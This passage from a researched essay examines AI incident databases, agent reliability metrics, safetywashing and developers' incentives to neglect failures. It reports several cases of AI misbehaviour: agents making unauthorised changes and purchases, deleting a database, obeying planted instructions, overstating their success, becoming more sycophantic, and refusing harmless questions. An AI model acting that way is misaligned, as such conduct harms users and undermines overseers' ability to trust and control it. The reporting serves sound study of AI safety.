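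A third study, from October 2026, covers children. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 incidents in which a minor was harmed or plausibly at risk, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Each incident received a single primary failure mode:

| Group of failures | Incidents | Largest failure mode in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and oversight | 779 | Breaking the norms of the setting (398) |
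| Misuse and abuse | 297 | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour and technical faults | 196 | Poor robustness or reliability (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | Leaks of private information |

An example from the largest group is My AI, a chatbot that Snap added in 2023 to an app popular with teenagers. It discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a failure to respect the setting, because the same answers might have been acceptable for adults.

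Malicious use makes up 17% of these cases, against 40% in Li and colleagues' study. The two figures are compatible because Jiao and colleagues included recommendation and decision systems as well as generative AI and allowed only one failure mode per case. Their coders also found it hard to tell failure modes apart. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on the failure mode, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.67, the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. They disagreed most over whether a case breached norms or rules, and whether misuse was improper or malicious.

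The single code can also hide the detail of a case most relevant to neglect. At a school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons detector flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the case as a reliability failure. They add that nobody had to confirm the alarm before officers responded, but this missing safeguard does not appear in the totals.

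The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts AI incidents by six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. Three are unintentional: failures of the AI, failures of the people overseeing it, and harm that results from where a system is deployed, even though it works. Making a model more accurate mainly addresses one of the six, failures of the AI.

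### Malicious use and the charge of neglect

These figures are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that most reported harm comes from errors developers overlooked. In March 2026 someone reportedly extorted $13,000 from a man in Washington State with an AI imitation of his daughter's voice. This kind of scam depends on the voice program working well. More testing for errors would not have protected the father, and a better program might have made the scam more convincing.

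But a case of malicious use can also involve a negligent developer. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. Jiao and colleagues code the case as malicious use, and note that the app placed no restriction on depicting identifiable minors. That is a missing safeguard, in the terms used for the triage tool, and the company almost certainly foresaw such pictures because the app was made to undress people in photographs.

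The published counts don't show how often this happened. Li and colleagues recorded 13 failures of safety guardrails and 19 cases of weak resistance to prompts meant to cause misbehaviour. Even if all 32 occurred in the 198 malicious-use incidents, at least 166 of those incidents would have no recorded safeguard failure. There may have been no reasonable safeguard to build, or the developer may never have built one. A missing safeguard wouldn't be counted, because the guardrail category covers only safety features that fail. News reports also rarely describe a product's internal protections.

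The proportion changes again when the sample is limited to incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 such incidents, and in 796 of them (42%) a system had failed, made an error or been attacked. This sample contains more product failures and less private misuse because scammers and anonymous trolls do not file with the SEC.

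These studies count incidents, so none of them can show which failures cause the most harm. Li and colleagues recorded nine physical harms, including five deaths, but each counts the same in the totals as a fake celebrity endorsement. The evidence supports the narrower claim that malicious use is a leading cause of *reported* generative-AI incidents, and that an unknown part of it was preventable.

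### Why reports can double while a system improves

Reported incidents are rising. Booth (2026), in TIME, put the increase at 50% year over year. The AI Incident Database added 109 entries between February and April 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026) and 148 in the next three months. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × harm per use × share of harm that gets reported

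Suppose hospitals triage 1 million patients a year with the tool described earlier, and it contributes to harm in 10 of every 100,000 cases. That makes 100 harmed patients a year. If journalists hear about one in ten, there are 10 reports. The vendor then improves the tool and halves the rate of harm. The table gives two ways the number of reports could still double.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if far more hospitals buy it | Year 2, if journalists also take more interest |
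|---|---|---|---|
| Patients triaged | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harmed per 100,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Patients harmed | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Share reported | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 10 | 20 | 20 |

In both versions of the second year, the tool is half as likely to harm each patient, but the number of reports doubles. The number of people harmed rises by 100 in one version and stays the same in the other. Someone who sees only the reports cannot tell which version happened, or whether the tool instead became twice as dangerous.

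Incident records usually lack a denominator, the amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues observe that outsiders rarely know how many people use a system or how many decisions it makes. They propose estimating use and harm separately for two periods, then comparing the trends. If use rises while harm per use falls, they call the trajectory "mitigating" and advise continued monitoring. If both rise, they call it "escalating".

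Their trial of the method shows that the number of entries may be a poor measure of the scale of harm. They estimated how many conversations US users had in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A language model searching the AI Incident Database found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The entries represented an estimated 2 harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the 2025 entries were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three combined many cases. One of those last three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a company happened to publish a figure that year, and the increase does not mean that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous.

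The OECD reports on the front page of its incident monitor that incidents have received more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share is a useful check on the impression that AI coverage consists mainly of disasters, but it does not show that systems have become safer, because the number of news stories does not measure how much AI is used.

Editors' choices also affect the totals. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes noticing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and then searching local coverage for earlier cases. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 entries on political influence that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a country. Some other entries added in those months concern events from years earlier, including a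 wrongful arrest dated 2021, so a chart of entries by the date they were added would wrongly show a wave of incidents in 2026.

### Harm that never becomes an entry

The Kosovo search also suggests that many incidents elsewhere go unrecorded. Its fifteen entries exist because an editor searched for incidents in a country that the international press seldom covers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that public databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English, and Allmendinger and colleagues add that they over-represent large companies. A benefits office in a small town may reject the wrong applicants for years without anyone writing about it, while a deepfake of a film star makes the news in several countries.

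Some failures stay private because the people who know about them have no reason to report them. Li and colleagues note that companies need not publish most of the faults they find in development and testing. Employees who use AI against their employer's rules will probably hide that use too. Existing reporting laws are narrow and mostly require reports to regulators, not to the public. So incident records are weakest on design and testing, when a developer could most easily have prevented the harm.

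A victim may not know that AI was involved. If the woman the triage tool marked "can wait" had gone home and died that night, her family might have blamed bad luck or a busy hospital, and no newspaper would have reported it as an AI incident.

Slow harm is even harder to record. Li and colleagues used two sources that both define an incident as a single event, so a gradual loss of creative skill or a child's growing dependence on a chatbot has no obvious date to record. Jiao and colleagues counted 316 cases of sexualisation in their child data, far more than any other type of harm to an individual child. They caution that this ranking reflects what becomes public, since emotional dependence develops in private and rarely produces an event to report. MIT likewise excludes job losses that accumulate over many events, because its scale rates one incident at a time.

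Incident records do include some broad harms when someone can measure them. Allmendinger and colleagues include changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The affected organisations could see the loss in their own visitor numbers, but readers who encountered less independent news would have had no comparable evidence.

Even a well-documented scandal may not fit the format of an incident database. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm began or stopped causing harm, and editors must choose between one entry for the whole affair and one for each family. A single entry would give the affair the same weight as one misdirected robotaxi, while thousands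 of entries would far outnumber all the other government cases in the database.

### Disputed entries

Some entries may not describe AI failures. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) lists at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business, one lasting 13 hours, and reports that Kiro, an AI coding tool, made unauthorised changes. Amazon blamed user error. Both accounts could be partly right if an employee gave the tool more access than it should have had, but a catalogue entry is not enough to establish that. Another OECD entry, from late 2026, classes a worldwide outage as an AI incident on the grounds that it affected an AI system and caused real harm, even though the company denied that AI was the cause. That standard could also cover a power cut that took a chatbot offline.

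Lawsuits cause a similar problem. In December 2026 the monitor listed a suit by parents in eight US states who allege that Google's Gemini tools damage children's education. It classed the case as an incident, meaning actual harm, based on the parents' claim. The AI Incident Database also includes alleged harms, but its editors usually put "allegedly" or "reportedly" in the title. A researcher who counts entries without reading them gives an untested complaint the same weight as a court judgment.

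Coding harm also requires judgement. When reports did not show whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues coded the worst plausible outcome. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down. Nobody knew whether the advice was wrong, so the researchers assumed that it was and that the owner suffered badly. They disclose this method, and it is a reasonable way to map risks, but it means their totals include some harm that may not have happened.

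### What companies tell investors

The databases depend on outsiders, so Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether companies report the same incidents themselves in the documents that US-listed companies must file with the SEC. They began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. They excluded most of these because the organisation was private or foreign, or could not be identified with confidence. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, 238 of them at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft.

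A search of the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed in the 12 months after an incident found specific mention of only 4 of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%. In three more cases, the company disclosed a related legal consequence, such as an investigation, without identifying the incident. For another 278, the filings contained general language about AI risk, but it matched both the technology and the harm in only 84. The filings contained nothing related to the remaining 22.

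Companies mostly disclosed an incident when it had cost them money or led to formal legal action. The reported financial effects included about $304 million at Zillow, a property company, and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving business. More severe incidents were not detectably more likely to be disclosed, though seven disclosures are too few to rule out a modest effect of severity. Companies made substantive disclosures about two of the 42 most severe incidents.

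This silence is not evidence that anyone broke the law. Companies must tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one injury may have no visible effect on a company as large as Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla state that an entry in the database does not create a duty to disclose. The result shows only that securities filings cannot fill the gaps in the incident records.

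Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with a larger sample, using language models to classify the incidents. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. The researchers also examined what each company had disclosed beforehand, which bears more directly on neglect. In 45% of cases, the company had warned investors about that type of risk before the incident began. Tesla had done so for 93% of its incidents, mainly by warning about accidents involving driver assistance.

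A dated warning shows that a company knew a type of failure was possible, but not that its engineers knew of the particular fault. Almost half of the valid matches the researchers checked relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable risk, including ones that nobody in the company has investigated. When an incident of an already disclosed type occurred, the next filing usually repeated the old warning unchanged or revised it only in general terms.

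## Do more capable systems fail less often?

A company that expects a type of failure can work on it directly, or it can build a more capable model and expect all kinds of failures to become rarer. If more capable models do fail less often, then capability work is also safety work, and a company that puts capability first is not neglecting safety.

The view that more capable systems fail less often rests partly on logic, since a system that was always right would never fail. Tests of AI agents also give it some support. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) scored six models on tasks such as customer service and managing a calendar. Their order closely matched general capability rankings, with average scores of 71 to 75 for the two best models and 63 to 68 for the two weakest. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) tested three models on instructions that contained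 mistakes, such as describing a function that the software did not have. When a DeepSeek model met a mistake, it recovered and finished the task in 56% of runs, and failed by following the mistake in 12%. For Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the figures were 27% and 30%.

Rabanser and colleagues argue instead that reliability needs its own effort. They concede that a perfectly accurate system would also be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Even the best configuration in *GuardianAgentBench* failed about one in four scenarios. Two imperfect systems can have the same accuracy and still differ greatly in how reliable they are.

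### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

Suppose an airline tests two agents on 100 kinds of refund request, and each succeeds 80% of the time. The steady agent always handles 80 kinds correctly and always fails on the other 20, which all involve group bookings. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on any request.

The airline then gives each agent every request five times. The chance of five successes in a row, averaged over the 100 kinds, is:

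steady agent: (80 × 1⁵ + 20 × 0⁵) / 100 = 80%

erratic agent: 0.8⁵ = 0.328, or about 33%

The airline can send group bookings to its staff and leave the rest to the steady agent. It can't write such a rule for the erratic agent, because any request might fail, including one that succeeded yesterday. Staff would have to check every refund, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. The airline would be little better off with the steady agent if its 20 failures had nothing visible in common, because staff couldn't tell in advance which requests would fail.

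The erratic agent is more useful when its work is easy to check. A programmer with a good automatic test for correct code could let it try five times and keep any version that passed. At least one attempt would succeed 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% of the time, while the steady agent would stay at 80%. Researchers write the chance of at least one success in k tries as pass@k, and the chance that all k tries succeed as pass^k. A developer who reports only pass@k would make the erratic agent look better than the steady one, though the airline should trust it less.

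### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues break their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same types of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
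| | Resources | How steady cost, time and other resource use are between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy kept when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Share kept when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | Share kept when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80% stated confidence succeed 80% of the time |
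| | Discrimination | Whether successes have higher stated confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1% could still have a good average.

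The researchers ran the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including changing bookings and issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the final results use only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats and asked the agents to rate their own confidence. A language model judged whether an agent had broken any rules.

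The study's February 2026 preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months. The final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models over 24 months and corrects a mistake that four readers noticed in the formula for outcome consistency.

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, the variance of those yes-or-no results is p(1 − p). The success rate fixes the variance completely. In February, however, the researchers divided the variance by the largest value possible at that same success rate, so the ratio could not distinguish one mixed record from another. A standard adjustment for small samples then raised the ratio to 1.25 for five runs. The score was 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which their formula rounded up to zero. As Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains, every task with mixed results therefore scored zero, whether the agent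 had succeeded four times or two. The corrected formula divides by 0.25, the largest variance that yes-or-no results can have at any success rate:

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The researchers average these scores over all tasks. The steady agent would score 1, and the erratic agent would score about 0.36 over a large number of runs. An agent that always fails would also score 1, so a high score does not mean that an agent succeeds often.

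### How far reliability lagged

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Newer models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their stated confidence also came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing the tasks an agent would complete from those it would fail. Most agents handled tool errors well, but a harmless rewording of the instructions could still sharply reduce their accuracy on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt the same task in more ways.

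The tracker's scores for the least and most accurate of the 15 agents show where reliability differs:

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

About four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability, which the researchers measure by the Brier score alone. That score depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that reported 100% confidence on every task would receive a score equal to its accuracy. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 95.5% between the Brier score and accuracy across chat models answering multiple-choice questions, and the same problem probably applies to agent tasks. Much of the apparent gain in reliability may therefore be accuracy counted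 a second time.

Consistency differs by only 0.05 between the two agents, which is the best evidence that capability alone does not make agents dependable. Robustness also differs by only 0.05, but it had little room to rise from 0.92. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the disruptions agents meet in use. They also ran each benchmark with a single set of surrounding software, and another set might give different results.

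### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

The newest models in that study have since been overtaken. Kelly and colleagues tested later ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on simple questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* has 136 groups of four similar questions. A model passes a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The five best models averaged 85.8% under this rule, with individual scores between 80.5% and 92.4%, compared with the 96% to 98% mentioned earlier for single tries.

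This rule magnifies small differences in accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole groups. Refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall.

The results also indicate whether a model is more like the steady agent or the erratic one. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have answered all sixteen tries correctly in only about 70% of the groups, but it did so in 92.4%. Most of its errors were repeated failures on the same questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

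These failures are hard to predict, although their consistency should make it easier to divide the work. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four questions, it usually failed on only one, so a user who had watched it answer the other three would have had no warning. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of the question, so asking another company's model to check the answer might not have helped.

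Kelly and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by keeping only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the scores do not show how often models fail on everyday requests. Individual volunteers were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, below the best models' single-try scores, but they were not asked to answer the variants or repeat the test.

Giving a model more time to reason can fix some types of failure while barely reducing others. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's group score in mathematics and similar tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on questions about images rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers.

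### Agents in less tidy surroundings

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added four everyday hazards to tasks that agents carry out in simulated apps. Someone other than the user might ask for a change, or a record might contain planted instructions. The agent might read text encouraging it to alter an app that the task did not involve. Or a tool might return an error without showing whether a payment had gone through, so the agent could pay twice by retrying.

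The average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all the hazards were present. Lia and Dipta stress that the strongest models lost the most percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%, but it kept 58% of its original success rate, compared with 45% for the average model. Greater capability meant a higher success rate even with the hazards present, but it did not protect the agent from them.

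Retrying did not help much. When Lia and Dipta let 13 of the models try each task four times, all but one solved fewer tasks in four attempts with the hazards than in one attempt without them. Random slips can't explain that pattern, but the most damaging hazard was a request from someone with no authority to change the task, and an agent that wrongly accepts such a request may accept it every time. The share of runs in which an agent overstated its success rose from 27.4% to 61.4%, so users would often have been unaware of the failure.

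Other failures did vary from run to run. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made tool calls fail or slow down with a probability of up to 60%. The chance that a model succeeded at least once in three tries hardly changed, but the chance that it succeeded all three times dropped sharply. Models that scored higher without these faults did not always lose less when the faults were added. Gemini 3.1 Pro started ahead of GLM-5-Turbo, but its score fell nearly twice as much.

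Developers can improve repeated success without a more capable model. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) studied earlier failures and wrote policies that added instructions or blocked certain actions at the points where agents had gone wrong. On 87 computing tasks, the share that GPT-5.6 Sol completed twice in a row rose from 64.4% to 73.6%. In a separate randomised comparison, agents succeeded on 61% of eligible tasks with the policies, 39% without them, and 36% with dummy interventions at the same moments, which is good evidence that the content of the policies mattered. However, Agarwal and Jain work for a company, Failproof AI, and policies written from known failures may help less on unfamiliar work.

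### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

The dispute also concerns failures other than inconsistency, such as bias, falsehoods and flattery. In 2024, Ren and colleagues tried to measure which of these diminish as models become more capable. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A positive correlation in this table means more capable models did better on the safety test.

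| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (giving answers that people prefer) | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval (avoiding discriminatory decisions) | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI (behaving ethically in text adventures) | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy (not just repeating the user's view) | −66.8% |

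*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post, reports that around half the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. A company could improve its scores on those by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They found that more capable models repeated common misconceptions less often but were more sycophantic.

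Those models are now old, and later work found weaker links. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested whether models resisted prompts designed to make them give harmful help. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the correlation between resistance and capability was only 0.08, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This may be partly because 11 of the 22 models tested for resistance refused every harmful request, so the test could not rank them against one another. But models with similar capability also differed in safety depending on which organisation had built them, which suggests that a developer's choices matter as well as its technical progress. *Beyond the Leaderboard* likewise reports that safety training reduced weaknesses substantially more than general capability gains would predict.

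### Is the gap closing?

The reliability gap on easy questions is closing quickly. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.4% of the groups in *Humanity's First Exam*, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4%, although accuracy on single tries rose by only one point. Claude Fable went from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. It is unclear from the scores whether these gains came from work on reliability or simply from more capable models.

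It is less clear whether more capable agents fail less often. Rabanser and colleagues have not published results for the GPT-6 or Claude 5 models, while Lia and Dipta found large losses in a model as recent as Claude Fable 5.1. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan calculate that agents would become fully reliable in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They do not expect it to. They think raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as raising it from 90% to 99%.

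Rabanser and colleagues also accept that reliability would stop mattering as a separate problem if accuracy became high enough. For high-stakes unsupervised work, they put the threshold between 99.9% and 99.999%. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% and once every 100 days at 99.999%. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which they sent to a US standards agency in March, states that no agent at the time came close to this threshold. The threshold is their judgement rather than a measurement, and a sensible figure would depend on how much harm a failure would do.

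### From benchmark scores to harm

A lower failure rate can still lead to more harm if people give the better system more work and check it less. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of 1,000 tasks a day and staff catch nine in ten of its mistakes, so ten get through. Its successor fails on only 1% of tasks, so the company gives it 20,000 a day and stops checking, and 200 mistakes get through. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. Greater capability also doesn't prevent malicious use, such as the voice-imitation scam described earlier.

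It is uncertain how well reliability scores predict harm. Rabanser and colleagues say their metrics could have revealed three known failures before release: Replit's coding agent deleting a database, OpenAI's Operator making an unauthorised purchase, and a New York City chatbot giving illegal business advice. However, they matched the metrics to the failures afterwards and did not run the tests on those products. Their explanations are plausible. For instance, asking the chatbot the same question several times would have been an easy way to find contradictory answers. But with twelve metrics, almost any failure will fit at least one in hindsight.

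*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cautions more broadly that safety depends on users and their circumstances as well as on the system. The same triage tool could be safe on a ward where nurses examine every patient but dangerous on one where they rely on its output. To find out whether a benchmark predicts harm, researchers would have to score several products before release, then compare the scores with the harm each product caused per use. This is closer to possible for driverless cars than for most AI products, because the driverless taxi company Waymo reports both its cars' mileage and their crashes.

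## Do developers really put failure modes second, and why?

A more capable model still fails in some ways, so someone has to look for those failures and fix them. Outsiders rarely see how much of a developer's budget goes to that work, but they can count research papers and published test results and, in one recent case, measure computing power.

### Measuring the neglect

Three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026. A language model sorted them by title and abstract and labelled 4.2% as AI safety. The safety share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

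Safety in this count mostly means preventing advanced models from behaving in unintended ways. Reliability and truthfulness had a separate category, as did fairness, so the share of papers about failure modes must be higher than 8.3%. But much of the safety research has little direct connection to products. Of the 2,328 safety papers, the largest group, 657, was about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), while only 53 were about monitoring.

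*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five AI companies and six US universities. Of the 9,439 papers on generative AI that these institutions produced from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178 (about 12%) concerned safety or reliability. When the researchers adjusted for how many of each paper's authors worked at each institution, the share was 16% at the companies and 12% at the universities. By this measure, the companies gave the subject more attention than the universities did.

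To find research on failures in use, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes topics, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and hallucination. These topics appeared in 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones. The corporate total was 67 papers, including nine on medicine and six on behavioural problems such as flattery. No paper from either group covered the risk that people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them.

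Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect, but their search was crude. It identified medical papers by words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about misread X-rays. It also picked up papers that had nothing to do with safety. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers belonged to the safety group. The small gap between 4% and 6% suggests that profit is not the whole explanation, since universities don't sell chatbots. Academics may avoid these topics partly because companies hold the records of how people use their products and rarely share them.

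The results a company publishes with a new model are a more direct sign of its priorities. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), compares which benchmark results developers reported for seven well-known models from 2025. It covers nine benchmarks for capability and nine for safety, factual accuracy and similar qualities. The developers had reported 36 of 63 possible results for the first group but only 5 of 63 for the second, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) includes this gap among its main findings.

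According to the chapter, developers also run their own safety tests but rarely publish them in a form that outsiders can compare. The count also depends on which benchmarks Stanford HAI chose. One of the nine is a 2021 test of bias, which a developer might reasonably have replaced with a harder test.

Spending would be better evidence, and one company has published a small part of its own. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research done by AI itself took about 12%. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company chose to measure computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most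 other inputs. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers agreed to slow down together.

Six per cent is a small share for a company that has long presented itself as the most concerned about safety. But the figure covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work. Computing power is also a poor measure of labour, because training a new model can occupy thousands of chips, while a doctor who checks a chatbot's answers for dangerous advice needs almost none.

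Papers are an even weaker measure of effort, and they can mislead in both directions. Companies keep most of their research on improving language models secret from rivals, which makes safety look like a larger part of their work than it is. But they also leave much of their safety testing unpublished, and some of what they publish is easy to miss. Anthropic puts many of its safety findings on a separate website, so a count based on its main research page would miss them. Published research also reduces harm only if someone uses it to change a product. A hospital that checks its triage tool against last year's patients may do more good than a published study, but it will probably not write a paper about it.

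The evidence therefore only partly supports the charge. Developers publish much less about failures than about capability, though safety's share of research is growing quickly. No public figures show how much they spend on finding and fixing failures in products already in use.

### Scores that reward averages

Benchmarks give developers a reason to fix common faults before dangerous ones. Suppose a team knows of two faults in a chatbot it will release in a month. One spoils the layout of a table in 2% of answers, and the other makes the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of a drug in 0.01%. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions that marks both as wrong, fixing the tables would add 200 correct answers, while fixing the doses would add only one, which nobody would notice on a chart.

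Public rankings strengthen this incentive. Stanford HAI found that the best-known ranking sites, such as Artificial Analysis and Arena, overwhelmingly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images. This is partly because other qualities are hard to score. A mathematics problem has the same answer everywhere, but a fairness measure that suits hiring software may not suit a diagnostic tool.

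Developers may concentrate on capability because they can measure it, without having decided that failures matter less. The effect on users is similar either way. The evidence for this explanation is mainly that the incentive exists. Published comparisons show what companies report, but outsiders cannot see how often a team chose one fix over another because of a score.

### Data work that earns little credit

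Many failures begin in the data. The triage tool's training records, for example, included too few heart attacks without chest pain. To find and fill that gap, someone would have to read the records, ask doctors what is missing and collect more cases, which is slow work that produces nothing impressive to demonstrate.

For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, Africa and the United States who were building AI for high-stakes fields such as health. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data caused damage later. The damage often took a long time to appear, and by then it was hard to undo. Interviewees said their profession recognized people for new models and treated data work as a chore.

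The sample was not random, so 92% is not an industry-wide rate. The interviews also predate today's chatbots, whose developers spend heavily on data. But they are direct testimony from people who did the work, and they show how a team can neglect a failure without any manager deciding to. If nobody's promotion depends on dealing with the missing patients, each person can reasonably leave that work to someone else.

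Maintenance has the same disadvantage, because it usually gives engineers nothing to announce. An engineer who checks every month whether a sepsis alert still works will usually find that it does.

### Competition

A developer that spends two more months on testing may lose customers to one that does not. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would expect steadily better models. Customers could also switch to models that anyone can download, which are often cheaper to run.

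Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, describes an unusually open inspection of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since helping rivals accelerate could be dangerous, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

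In principle, competition could also make products safer, because customers might leave a company after a serious accident. But this requires customers to be able to tell a safe product from an unsafe one before they buy. They can easily compare coding scores, but Stanford HAI's comparison is missing 58 of 63 safety results, so they have much less information about failures.

These facts establish that the pressure exists, but showing that it led a particular company to release a particular product too early would take evidence about that decision.

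### When other people bear the harm

A company can neglect a failure even when its managers understand the risk and calculate correctly. Suppose a failure has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in harm. The company would bear 10% of that harm through compensation and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. Fixing it completely would cost $2 million a year.

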